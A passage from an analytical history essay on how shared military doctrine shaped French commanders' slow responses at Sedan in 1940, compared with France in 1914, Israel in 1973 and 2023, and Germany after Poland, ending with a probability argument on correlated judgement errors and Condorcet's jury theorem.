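| 20:00 | Infantry on the nearest hills | Lafontaine has a plan to retake the river bank, but waits for an order to begin |
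| 14 May, 01:00 | A pontoon bridge, then lorries and armoured cars | Still no order to attack |
| 05:00 | No tanks yet | Lafontaine issues his orders |
| 07:20 to 07:30 | First tanks | Half of the counter-attack advances |
| 08:45 | Tanks on the Bulson ridge | French tanks arrive a few minutes behind them |
| 10:45 | Heavier tanks and guns arriving | Lafontaine orders a retreat as the other half reaches its starting line |

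Lafontaine had two fresh infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for the counter-attack. That evening he saw his own division running away, and he had reports that German tanks were already over the river. Under French doctrine, a general in this position was supposed to establish a line, study the ground and prepare a coordinated attack under the control of his superiors. Lafontaine did much of this. He reconnoitred, tried to rally fleeing soldiers and drove from one headquarters to another looking for Grandsard, who was also out inspecting the ground. He issued his orders nine hours after making his plan.

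Those hours mattered because Guderian had no tanks south of the river until about 15 hours after the first crossings. Frieser (2013) judges in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, that a quick thrust by just these two regiments and two battalions would have put the Germans in crisis. Even when the attack came late and at half strength, it did well at first. German anti-tank shells bounced off the French tanks, and one German tank company had only a single working vehicle left, which its crew drove back and forth to look like many. Then heavier German weapons arrived, and only 10 of the 40 French tanks survived.

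Doctrine explains only part of the nine hours. Lafontaine had to search for his superior partly because bombs had cut the cables. The false report also made careful preparation sensible, since light tanks and infantry could not simply charge an armoured division. Even an earlier order might not have brought the second regiment and its tanks up in time. Doctrine's influence is clearest in Lafontaine's belief that he needed permission even though he had a plan and troops to carry it out. It also shows in the tanks, which were built to accompany infantry and had a top speed of 24 kilometres an hour. They took an hour and a quarter to cover the last two kilometres to the ridge.

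### Flavigny's armoured division

Flavigny's decision is easier to judge, because the troops he commanded had not run away. He had the 3rd Armoured Division and a regular motorised infantry division. The armoured division had 138 battle tanks, many of them B1 bis heavies with thicker armour and bigger guns than any German tank. Flavigny had also helped to create the cavalry's light mechanised divisions and had commanded the first of them, so he was not a sceptic about tanks.

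For 14 May, Huntziger ordered Flavigny to contain the breach and then attack north towards Sedan. On the way up, Flavigny met the remains of the 55th Division retreating and learned that Lafontaine's attack had failed. The armoured division, which was less than two months old, arrived late and then had to refuel. Late in the afternoon, when it was nearly ready, Flavigny called off the attack and spread its tanks along about 20 kilometres, in small groups that each blocked a road or track.

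This was colmatage, with the army's most powerful tanks plugging the breach. According to Intersec (2024), French doctrine called for one force to seal the breach and another to mass for the counter-attack, but there were not enough troops at Sedan for both. The general had to choose, and the French had learned to seal first. They also expected to have time to counter-attack afterwards, since most French generals had counted on a longer German assault.

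The Germans did not give them that time. On the same day Guderian turned two of his three panzer divisions west, towards the Channel, and left the third to guard the bridgehead with one infantry regiment. For a while his southern flank was open to the attack that Flavigny had cancelled. Under pressure from Georges, Huntziger ordered the attack again on 15 May, but by then the French tanks were scattered over the countryside. They took too long to collect, and Flavigny cancelled the attack a second time.

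His men then fought for three days over Stonne, a village on high ground south of Sedan that changed hands 17 times. One B1 bis took 140 hits and knocked out 13 German tanks. Unwillingness to fight is therefore an unlikely explanation for the delay.

A massed attack on the evening of the 14th might still have failed. The Germans had at least 600 tanks over the river by nightfall, though many were heading west, and the French division had hardly trained together. Flavigny had good reason to fear losing it in one afternoon. But the defensive line he chose instead lay across roads that Guderian did not intend to use.

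Lafontaine's and Flavigny's late responses were not independent, so they are weaker evidence of a pattern than two separate cases would be. Both men served under the same army commander and faced the same panic, and Lafontaine's failure was one of Flavigny's reasons for caution.

### Gembloux

The ground at Gembloux suited an attacker better than the ground at Sedan did. The Germans had no large river to cross at Gembloux, which lies in the gap between the Dyle and the Meuse. The Belgians had promised to prepare defences there but had built almost none, so the French First Army, under General Georges Blanchard, had to dig in when it arrived. It had a few days to do so because the Cavalry Corps went ahead and delayed the Germans around Hannut, 35 kilometres to the north-east.

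The 3rd and 4th Panzer Divisions attacked at Gembloux on 14 and 15 May, with infantry divisions beside them. The French had rehearsed this kind of battle. General Gaston Billotte, the army group commander, had warned that German tanks might attack from the sixth day of the campaign, and they came on the fifth. The French infantry held strongpoints in depth along a line their commanders had chosen, with artillery firing from behind them. The French IV Corps lost about 2,000 killed, wounded and missing, but the Germans did not break through. First Army withdrew only because the German breakthrough at Sedan threatened to encircle it.

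So the methodical battle could stop panzer divisions in 1940. The same doctrine worked at Gembloux, where the French expected the attack, and failed at Sedan, where it surprised them, but the two battles differed in too many other ways to conclude that surprise made the difference.

The French defence was thinner at Sedan than at Gembloux. French doctrine gave a division a front of six or seven kilometres on open ground. First Army had about 30 kilometres for all its divisions at Gembloux, while the 55th Division alone held 20 kilometres at Sedan. When the Germans attacked, it was still shortening this to 14 as a second B division moved in beside it. First Army's infantry also included motorised divisions and regulars from North Africa, who were among the best in the army, and they had anti-tank guns that the divisions at Sedan lacked. Historians quoted by Intersec warn against treating the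 B divisions as typical of the French. German dive-bombers attacked at Gembloux too, but the eight-hour bombardment at Sedan was the heaviest anyone had yet carried out. The Germans had sent most of their heavier tanks to the Ardennes, and their attack in Belgium was partly a diversion, meant to hold First Army in place.

Some differences favoured Sedan over Gembloux. Sedan's defenders had the Meuse in front of them, hills behind, and 174 guns against Guderian's 141. Still, troop quality, frontage and air attack could together explain most of what happened on the river bank on 13 May, without surprise as a factor.

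They explain less about Flavigny, who had regular infantry and the best tanks in France and was still slow. A similar hint comes from Marc Bloch, a historian who served as a reserve officer on First Army's staff and wrote *Strange Defeat* in the months after the collapse. His commander, Blanchard, had held at Gembloux. Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* retells how Bloch saw Blanchard later in May, after his forces had been cut off, "sitting in tragic immobility" and staring at a map. A corps commander had begged Blanchard to do something, no matter what. Blanchard's training was the same as it had been at Gembloux, but he had expected that battle and did not expect this one. By then, though, First Army was in a nearly hopeless position, and a general trained in any doctrine might have done the same.

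### Did the Germans see it coming?

The Harvard historian Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the Germans planned around mistakes they expected the Allies to make. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, May believed that German intelligence expected the Allies to respond slowly, and that this expectation helped to redirect the offensive.

A longer review, the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, describes how the Germans learned what to expect from the Allies. German analysts studied the French Army's orders, which were so detailed that units were unlikely to carry them out quickly. Repeated false alarms between October 1939 and May 1940 also let the Germans watch how the Allies reacted whenever they expected an attack. French intelligence collected reports too, but assigned nobody to put them together.

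The Germans needed to predict that the Allies would rush into Belgium, and there is good evidence that they did. Porch, who disagrees with much that historians say about French doctrine, accepts in the HistoryNet article that French movements during the alerts convinced the Germans, and that this helped win support for the Ardennes plan at headquarters. But the Germans had predicted Gamelin's plan, which they could have learned by watching French troop movements, without reading French doctrine.

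The expectation that the French would then be slow to correct themselves has more to do with doctrine, and the evidence for it is weaker. May gives a large role to Lieutenant-Colonel Ulrich Liss, who headed the army's intelligence section for the western armies and played the Allied side in war games. Such games were a normal way to test a plan, since the Germans had greatly increased their number and variety between the wars (Vego, 2012, *German War Gaming*). The most specific account of Liss's role is an unsourced post in an online forum thread, *What wargames were used by the General Staff?*. It describes a map game that General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, held in March 1940. In that account, the officer playing the Allies, named as "List", delayed their moves by 24 to 48 hours. Earlier games had ended in stalemate or failure, but this one came close to a decisive German victory.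 Many of the officers present objected that he had slowed the French down to make the plan look good.

If the post is right, a German officer identified and quantified the French error two months before the battle, which would be very strong evidence of foresight. It would also show that most of the experts in the room did not believe him.

Frieser gives reasons to doubt that the Germans had much of a design for the campaign. He calls it "an operational act of despair" that succeeded to everyone's surprise, and says the Germans made it a doctrine only afterwards. The planning record fits this fairly well. Rothbrust (1988) writes in *The Cut of the Scythe* that in September 1939 the German army had no plan for an offensive in the west, and its leaders thought it unready for one. The first plan went through Belgium, just as Gamelin expected. In January 1940 a German officer carrying a copy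 landed by mistake at Mechelen, in Belgium, and Hitler ordered a new plan. General Erich von Manstein had been pressing for an attack through the Ardennes, which displeased Halder and the army's commander-in-chief so much that Halder moved Manstein to another post, according to The History Reader's *Manstein and Sichelschnitt*.

Even after Halder came to support the plan, he did not plan for the speed that beat the French. At a map exercise in February, Guderian proposed crossing the Meuse on the fifth day. By Guderian's later account, Halder called this senseless and wanted to wait for the infantry until the ninth or tenth day. A French general who expected the Germans to pause at the river was therefore thinking much like Halder, the German chief of staff.

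German commanders improvised a good deal at Sedan as well. Guderian's superior, General von Kleist, ordered a single massed air strike, but the air commander, General Loerzer, went ahead with the rolling attacks he had arranged with Guderian. Loerzer later said that Kleist's order had arrived too late. After the crossing, the high command wanted to stop until the infantry caught up, but Guderian drove on. In the interview *Success of the German Army*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro calls the victory "almost accidental".

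May and Frieser can both be partly right. A few German officers expected the French to be slow, and one may have said how slow. The army as a whole attacked without relying on French slowness, and Guderian exploited the delay when it occurred.

### A bad plan, bad execution or bad luck

Shuster thinks the Allies lost before the fighting began. They had 151 divisions against 135 German ones, but their best troops were 240 kilometres from the decisive point. Gamelin had prepared for only one enemy course of action, the one he would have chosen himself. In October 1939 he did mention a possible German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, but nobody pursued the idea when the Allies settled their plans in November. On the morning of the invasion he asked Georges, "can you see how we can do anything else?" Georges saw no alternative because the Allies had no other plan. Bloch, whom Shuster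 quotes, had no doubt that "our whole plan of campaign was wrong".

The best explanation of why the French were so weak at Sedan is that they expected the main attack in Belgium, and that expectation had little to do with the doctrine of methodical battle. The British shared it and supported the advance, though they had not trained from French manuals. Georges and Prételat had trained from them, yet they saw the danger in the centre. If a shared assumption misled the Allies about where the attack would come, it was broader than French doctrine. They may simply have remembered 1914, when the Germans came through Belgium.

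Shuster goes too far in claiming that the situation was already hopeless and that doctrine and tactics only made it worse. If Frieser is right about the night of 13 May, the French still had a chance to contain the mistake. The Dyle plan did not require Flavigny to scatter his tanks.

Porch partly defends Gamelin's plan, which would have kept the war away from France's northern industry and gained allies, and might have worked against the original German plan. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (2000), his review of Kier's book, he argues that the problem was the failure to carry out doctrine effectively, not the doctrine itself. Much of the record from Sedan supports him. French doctrine did not call for holding 20 kilometres with one division of half-trained reservists, or for sending a new armoured division into battle short of fuel. Frieser also considers both sides'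 military systems sound and thinks that execution decided the campaign.

*Case Yellow* (Porch, 2022) reconstructs the panic at Bulson from the papers of a secret post-war committee on suspicious withdrawals. Porch argues that soldiers panic in most wars, so Bulson does not prove that the French lacked the will to fight. The panic mattered because of where it happened. *France in the Age of Total War* (Porch, 2022), another chapter of the same book, finds that army leaders had no coherent vision of how the arms and services should work together. If so, the French had too little common doctrine in one important respect, which is plausible given the air force's absence over the crowded Ardennes roads.

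But failures of doctrine and failures of execution are hard to separate when it comes to command. In the HistoryNet article, Porch himself wrote that the army could defend France as long as the Germans behaved predictably, and that its greatest weakness "at all levels" was in dealing with the unexpected. He blamed over-centralised command, poor communications and a lack of flexibility. The manuals taught centralised command, so it was not a failure to carry out the doctrine. Bloch blamed the leaders of 1940 more personally, for not keeping their minds supple enough to criticise their own prejudices. He was an eyewitness, but an angry one, and he also blamed politicians, trade unions and the middle class.

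Luck also played a part. The Germans struck while one French division was still moving in beside another. A garbled message from one artillery observer led troops to abandon much of the French position. In the 10th Panzer Division's sector, French shells destroyed 81 of 96 boats and the attack nearly failed, but Sergeant Walter Rubarth and ten men crossed on their own initiative and knocked out seven bunkers. Gué, writing for the French Army, points out that the Germans took a large risk by going through the Ardennes at all. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* argues that what French officers met was not wholly new to them, since they had believed in the rapid offensive themselves before 1914.

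But the French had luck too, because no tank crossed the Germans' bridge for more than six hours after they finished it. An army that reacts slowly makes poor use of such luck, and "America's *Strange Victory*", another review of May's book, describes a war lost in four days because French generals could not react quickly to convincing evidence.

### How much the shared frame explains

The plan, the bombing and the state of the B divisions account for the loss of the river bank at Sedan. French doctrine was not the reason the weakest divisions were there, their telephone cables were cut or panic started at Bulson. But it helps explain what French commanders did over the next two days, when they still had troops to use.

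Several of the French commanders at Sedan seem to have assumed that they had time. Huntziger took the fall of the town calmly, expecting his reserves to steady the front. Lafontaine spent the night preparing an attack that depended mainly on reaching the Germans before they were ready. Flavigny chose to seal off the breakthrough. These men differed in rank, in the quality of their troops and in their views on tanks, so their common training is a likelier explanation than personal weakness. It may account for some of Lafontaine's nine-hour delay, with the broken cables and the false report accounting for the rest. It explains more of Flavigny's decision, because he had a formation available and used it as the manuals would suggest. His choice lost the French at least a day while Guderian was driving for the Channel.

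The French commanders did not all make the same mistake. Billotte saw at once that the bridges at Sedan would decide the campaign, and begged for air attacks on them. He had little else that could reach them in time. The Allies lost 167 aircraft in the attacks on 14 May. Georges and Flavigny had come up through the same army, but they disagreed about whether to attack. Flavigny called off his attack on the evening of 14 May, and Georges, who had broken down in tears during the first days of the battle, still insisted on it the next day.

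## Comparing armies: France in 1914, Germany in 1939, Israel in 1973 and 2023

Historians cannot tell from France's defeat in 1940 alone whether shared assumptions tend to produce this kind of failure or whether France happened to have bad generals. So they look for the same sequence in other armies: most of the leaders share an assumption, evidence turns up against it, they find a reason to discount the evidence, and the enemy surprises them. The best-known earlier example is the French Army of 1914, whose doctrine was almost the opposite of its 1940 doctrine.

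### France in 1914: the all-out offensive

In February 1911 Colonel Louis de Grandmaison gave two lectures to officers of the army staff, published that year as *La notion de sûreté et l'engagement des grandes unités*. He objected to the habit of sending advance guards to locate and test the enemy before committing the main force. He argued that an army that waits to find out what the enemy is doing has already given up the initiative. He told the officers that imprudence was the best form of safety in an attack, because a fast, violent attack stops the enemy from carrying out any plan of their own.

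*Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson, 2014) dates the rise of the *offensive à outrance*, or all-out offensive, to the years 1906 to 1911, when French military writers turned from history to psychology and treated faith and sacrifice as the keys to victory. Charles Ardant du Picq, a colonel killed in 1870, had already argued that a defender is always at a moral disadvantage against an attacker, as Jouko recounts in *Tulta päin!*, a Finnish study of French military thought.

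The French had once drawn a different lesson from 1870. Jouko notes that the infantry regulations of 1875 abandoned attacks in column because of the losses, and that the field regulations of 1883 warned that frontal attacks might fail. Later wars supported this lesson. In South Africa, Boer farmers with modern rifles pinned down British troops. In Manchuria in 1904 and 1905, observers saw trenches, barbed wire and battles that lasted for weeks without a decision.

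French officers studied these wars closely, and teachers at the staff college pointed out that the attacker had won both, though with heavy losses. Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the college and later ran it, argued that better rifles must favour the attack, using a calculation that Van Evera (1984) reproduces in *The Cult of the Offensive*. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch didn't account for men in a trench being much harder to hit than men crossing a field.

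Cosson argues that French officers adopted the all-out offensive partly because the Russo-Japanese War frightened them. They saw in Manchuria a war without movement or heroism, and they wanted to avoid being trapped in one. If Cosson is right, the evidence against the doctrine made it more attractive to them.

The war plan of General Joseph Joffre, who became commander-in-chief designate in 1911, also rested on a shared assumption that the Germans would not put reserve troops in their main attack. Without them, Germany would have too few men to sweep through Belgium west of the Meuse. Kiesling (2010) describes the warnings against this assumption in *Strategic Thinking*. Joffre's predecessor, General Victor Michel, expected a deep German advance into Belgium and proposed to meet it by combining French reserve and active regiments. The army's senior council unanimously rejected his proposal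 in 1911. One member called Michel a "looney" and said there was nothing to consider, and the war minister removed him. In April 1914 French intelligence obtained German documents that described the use of reserves alongside active troops, but Joffre kept the plan.

Michel's scheme had technical faults, which Joffre later listed, but the council rejected it for other reasons. Other critics had no more success. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, which draws on the papers of General Castelnau, Joffre's deputy until late 1913, reports that General Lanrezac submitted a note of objections shortly before the war and that a member of parliament later found it still sealed in its envelope. Once the war began, Joffre's operations chief, Henri Berthelot, assumed that German divisions could march no more than 25 kilometres a day, when they could manage 45. The head of intelligence told him about intercepted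 signals from several large German units facing Castelnau's army at Morhange, in Lorraine. Berthelot went on telling colleagues that nobody was there, and Castelnau's three corps met four German corps.

Between 20 and 23 August 1914 the Germans defeated all five French armies, which lost 200,000 men killed, wounded or missing. On 24 August Joffre told the war minister that the troops had not shown the offensive qualities he had hoped for. This is about as clear a case of explaining away failure as the records offer, because if attacks fail only for lack of offensive spirit, no failed attack can count as evidence against the doctrine of the offensive. But on the same day Joffre's headquarters also warned the armies that infantry had been attacking from too far away, before the artillery had prepared the attack.

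### Did the regiments believe it?

Historians disagree about how much of this doctrine reached the troops. *The Men Who Brought the Doctrine of the Offensive à Outrance* (Sanders, 2026) describes a clearly defined doctrine that the army's best minds developed in near consensus. Cosson thinks it was most strongly rooted in the barracks. Two-year service, introduced in 1905, left officers with less time to train a wider mix of recruits, and the new theories gave them simple drills for simple tactics.

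Theatrum Belli argues almost the reverse. The regulations in force were moderate and not strictly binding, and they recommended short rushes, cover and constant supporting fire. They were hard to reconcile with what the staff college taught, and most officers had neither the time nor the inclination to read them. The regiments also had too little training to carry them out. France had four camps large enough to exercise an army corps, while Germany had 22, and only a third of French regiments spent time in such a camp each year. A French captain rarely had more than half his company at training, and got used to commanding 80 quiet men by voice, which was useless with 300 in a bombardment. Porch had already challenged the standard account in a book on the pre-war army. According to Bond's review of that book, *The March To The Marne* (1982), Porch mainly disagreed with historians who attributed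 the casualties of 1914 and 1915 to professional officers and their doctrine.

Theatrum Belli relies heavily on Castelnau's papers, which present him very favorably. Still, its argument about training is persuasive, since men who cannot use cover will attack in the open whatever their manual recommends. But poor training does not explain everything, because the worst disaster, at Rossignol, where more than 7,000 French soldiers died, involved troops from the elite Colonial Corps. Their generals had sent them forward without knowing what was in front of them, much as Grandmaison had recommended.

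Comparing France with Germany further weakens the case against the doctrine. Theatrum Belli finds little difference between the French and German infantry regulations, and both praised the attack. Marril's *L'offensive à outrance* (2014) describes it in its title as a doctrine shared by all the great military powers. A belief both sides held cannot explain why one of them won. German training, heavy artillery and Joffre's plan are more likely explanations, though the doctrine may well explain why every army lost so many men in its attacks.

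The French also recovered. Days after losing at Morhange, Castelnau beat the pursuing Germans at the Charmes gap, and in September the French and British won on the Marne. The losses forced the army to innovate, and *The French Army and the Military Revolution of the First World War* (2014) describes it as more powerful and more mobile than its opponent by 1918. The French had room to retreat in 1914 and four years to learn, neither of which they had in 1940.

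### Israel in 1973: the Concept

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together and achieved almost complete surprise. An Israeli government commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, issued its first report in April 1974. The commission attributed the surprise largely to an assumption that military intelligence called the Concept. This was an estimate of the enemy rather than a doctrine about how to fight, but it also gave officers a shared way to interpret events.

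Under the Concept, Israeli analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air and cripple the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would not start a major war without Egypt. Their estimate for Syria therefore depended on their estimate for Egypt. As long as they believed that Egypt was still waiting for its weapons, they would not take Syrian tanks opposite the Golan Heights as a sign of war, however many there were.

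The Concept had good sources and was probably correct until the autumn of 1972. President Sadat then decided on a limited war, in which Egyptian troops, protected by ground-based anti-aircraft missiles, would take a strip of land across the Suez Canal. This plan did not require long-range bombers. The commission criticised military intelligence for not re-examining the Concept as conditions changed. Events had also seemed to confirm the Concept. When Israel partly mobilised in May 1973 after warnings of an attack, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, and no attack came.

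In early October 1973, Egypt brought men and bridging equipment up to the canal, Syria massed its armour, and the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries. Israeli analysts attributed the Egyptian movements to an exercise and the Syrian ones to fear of an Israeli attack. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for a war, but his superior did not pass them on. On 5 October the intelligence branch listed the signs of an Egyptian offensive but still concluded that war was unlikely, because it saw no change in Egypt's view of the balance of forces. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

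Whether most Israeli officers believed the Concept is less clear. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, argues in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that many had doubts, and blames a few people at the top of military intelligence. On this account, Zeira let his superiors think that special listening devices in Egypt were switched on when they were not, and the generals and ministers were reassured when the devices gave no warning. They were all wrong because they depended on one man's judgement, a problem that needs a different remedy from many people misreading the same evidence.

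### Israel in 2023: a deterred enemy

On October 7, 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began, Hamas and its allies broke out of Gaza, killed more than 1,200 people and kidnapped 251. The Israeli army's first main inquiries, published in February 2025, found years of flawed assumptions about Hamas, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The central assumption, according to PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*, was that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the army also believed it had deterred Hamas from any major action.

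The Israeli army had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall. Accounts differ on when the army obtained it. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* gives 2022, while Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* gives 2018. Both dates could be right, since Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that intelligence found the core of the plan in 2018 but did not tell some of the senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the war. Intelligence dismissed the plan as unrealistic. According to the German broadcaster DW, planners expected a ground attack to cross the border at no more than eight points, but Hamas crossed at more than 60.

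Not everyone dismissed Hamas's plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an e-mail in which a sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". There were other signs the night before the attack. Michigan Public (2025) reports an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, into 45 SIM cards that had gone live since the evening of 5 October. Agents discounted them because a similar number had gone live at the same time a year earlier and nothing had happened.

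In JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, an official who presented the army's findings said that over the years there had been no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?" Yet the army had studied the 1973 war for half a century and had set up a devil's-advocate office because of it.

In November 2025 a panel of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman reported on 25 of the army's inquiries. Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, lists a failed "perception of reality" about Gaza among the six main causes. According to Israel National News, the panel blamed the General Staff, the operations and intelligence directorates, Southern Command and the Gaza Division. These five bodies did not form their judgments independently, because four of them relied on the intelligence directorate for information and some received very little. Their failures are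 therefore weaker evidence of a shared frame at every level than they might seem. Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, reports that the chief of staff knew nothing about the plan called Jericho Wall. If so, he could not have misread it.

The army's findings also call for caution because it was investigating itself, and PBS notes that it released only a summary of its report in February 2025. "We all believed it" is a fairly comfortable finding for an institution because it makes no one in particular responsible. An outside inquiry might distribute the blame differently, but three years after the attack the government had still not set up a state commission, as Yonatan (2026) recounts in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*. Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry* predicts that any future panel will fault more officers than ministers, as the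 Agranat Commission did. That commission recommended removing the chief of staff and Zeira, but did not hold the prime minister or the defence minister responsible.

### Germany after Poland: criticism after a victory

German officers shared a doctrine at least as thoroughly as the French, so they help test whether common teaching by itself makes an army rigid. Williamson Murray's *The German Response to Victory in Poland* (1981) examines what they did after defeating Poland in about five weeks in the autumn of 1939. The high command collected reports from units at every level, and Murray found that the reports became more critical as they went up the chain of command, whereas in most organisations bad news gets milder on the way up. The problems reported included infantry that was slow to attack, bad march discipline and poorly trained reserve divisions. The high command ran a training programme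 through the winter to address these problems. It also turned four light divisions, which had proved too weak, into panzer divisions.

The generals had a motive for criticizing the army's performance in Poland, because Hitler wanted to attack France that autumn and most of them did not. On 5 November the army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, told Hitler that the infantry had lacked fighting spirit in Poland, hoping to delay the offensive. Some of the criticism may therefore have been exaggerated. But the army did train over the winter, which it would not have needed to do if the criticism had been only an excuse.

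A more serious limit is that the Germans were asking whether their troops had lived up to the doctrine, which they could answer without finding fault with the doctrine itself. When the same army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its leaders expected to win in a few months. That August, Halder, still chief of staff, wrote in his diary that they had reckoned with about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. So the self-criticism that Murray admired did not extend to the army's assumptions about its enemy, which is where the French and the Israelis went wrong.

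### Why doctrines last

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and starts from how large organisations behave. Armies rely on routine, and a new doctrine disrupts training, equipment and careers. The officers who could order one have risen by mastering the old one. Posen argues that armies therefore seldom innovate on their own. They also tend to prefer the offensive, because an attacker can follow a plan and leave the enemy to react. Change usually follows a defeat, or comes from civilian leaders who see a growing threat and intervene, often with the help of a dissenting officer. Posen's best example is British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers gave priority to fighters while the air force's leaders preferred bombers.

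These four cases do not show civilians playing that part. In 1911 a civilian minister removed the French general who was right about Belgium. In 1939 the German Army reviewed itself, and the main obstacle was a political leader who wanted to attack at once. Outsiders can help correct an army's view only if they do not share it, and Israeli ministers in 2023 could hardly do so if, as DW's account of the inquiry suggests, decision-makers shared the army's view of Hamas. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, finds partial support for Posen's approach in the US Army. Outside threats explain much of how its doctrine changed in the twentieth century, particularly early in the Cold War, but towards the end of that war the army's wish for autonomy became influential again.

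Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) puts more weight on what officers stood to lose, and one of its chapter titles describes the French strategy of 1914 as an "institutional defense". French republicans wanted a short-service army that relied on reservists, which would be enough to hold a line. An army that had to attack at once needed long service and professional officers. The doctrine therefore protected the kind of army that officers wanted to belong to, whether or not they thought of it that way.

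Van Evera argues that a "cult of the offensive" extended beyond the general staffs to politicians and the public all over Europe, and that it was a principal cause of the war. He supports this with a wide range of quotations. A British general wrote that the Briton "makes little or no study" of the defensive, and some Belgian officers wanted their small country to attack so that the great powers would not ignore it. But quotations show what people were willing to say in public, which can mislead. Kiesling gives the example of Joffre, who had tried since 1910 to get heavier guns and knew that the Germans had the advantage. In January 1914 he still gave the senior council a reassuring report, which he later defended as necessary for morale.

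French history does not fit well with any theory that armies naturally prefer to attack. If Cosson and Elizabeth Kier are both right, the same worry about half-trained conscripts led French officers to favour the bayonet rush before 1914 and a closely controlled defence in the 1920s. Organisational interests may do more to explain why an army holds on to a doctrine than why it chose that doctrine.

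Kiesling's own explanation, that armies look for information they can live with, fits more of the cases. Joffre could not solve the problem of a German sweep through Belgium with the troops he had, so he avoided thinking about it. Believing the warnings of October 1973 would have required Israel to call up its reservists, as it had in May for nothing. The German generals readily accepted the reports written after Poland, which described faults that a winter's training could correct. But this theory is very hard to refute. Kiesling concedes that such reasoning does not appear in the records, because commanders do not admit to it.

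### What the comparison cannot show

Historians picked most of these cases because they ended badly. Testing whether shared assumptions cause disasters would also require studying armies that held equally rigid assumptions and came to no harm, and flexible armies that lost anyway. There must be many of both, but few people write books about a general staff that kept the same beliefs for 30 years and was never attacked. The contrast case, Germany in 1939, is biased toward success. The German army's self-criticism after the Polish campaign is famous partly because Germany then beat France, in a campaign it could have lost at Sedan.

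The cases are also not independent. The French generals of 1940 had learned caution from the slaughter of 1914, and the Israeli army of 2023 had been studying its own failure of 1973. Because the four failures come from only two armies, they are weaker evidence than failures in four different armies would be.

Hindsight also distorts each case. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. Those who were told an ending thought it had been more likely all along, even when it was false. Historians of surprise attacks are open to the same bias because they always know the ending. Kiesling makes a related point about 1914, when the German plan was "knowable" to the French, which does not mean they knew it.

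Suppose an intelligence service receives one alarming report a month for ten years, and one of the 120 comes before a real attack. An inquiry will start from the attack and find that report. But the analysts had 119 others that looked much like it, and someone who dismissed all 120 would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

That arithmetic is a better excuse for the estimate than for the lack of precautions. A commander can keep forces in reserve against an attack that seems unlikely. Ynet's sources believe that Southern Command might have requested and received more troops on the Gaza border if its senior officers had known how long Hamas had been working on the plan.

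## Probability theory: what correlation does to a group's judgement

An army that asks five officers for their view instead of one hopes that they will not all make the same mistake. Probability theory can show how much protection asking five gives when the officers err independently, and how much of that protection is lost when they tend to err on the same cases, but how alike real officers are has to be measured.

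The calculation starts from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and every member of a group has the same chance, better than one half, of getting it right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. With those figures, the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion votes.

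Five officers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, gain less from a majority vote, but still a good deal. All five are right 33 per cent of the time, exactly four 41 per cent and exactly three 20 per cent, so the majority is right 94 per cent of the time.

Officers who never confer can still make correlated judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are correlated whenever something influences several voters at once, such as the same evidence, concepts or methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so that they cannot sway one another. If the economists all read the same misleading bank accounts, or interpret them with the same faulty theory, they will still all be wrong.

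### Five officers and a new situation

Now suppose that the five officers learned the same doctrine, and that it fits 90 per cent of the situations they meet. In these familiar situations, each officer is right 88 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of situations are new, and the doctrine misleads the officers, so each is right only 8 per cent of the time. Within each kind of situation, their errors are independent. Each officer is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would see no difference in their overall accuracy.

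An inspector who tested the officers in pairs would find both wrong in 9.8 per cent of situations, mostly new ones. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4 per cent. The correlation between their errors is 0.36, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the officers are always right or wrong together.

The majority of the five is now right 89 per cent of the time instead of 94, so it is wrong almost twice as often. Adding officers hardly helps, because a larger staff comes closer to always being right in familiar situations but also closer to always being wrong in new ones. Its accuracy never rises above 90 per cent, however many officers are added.

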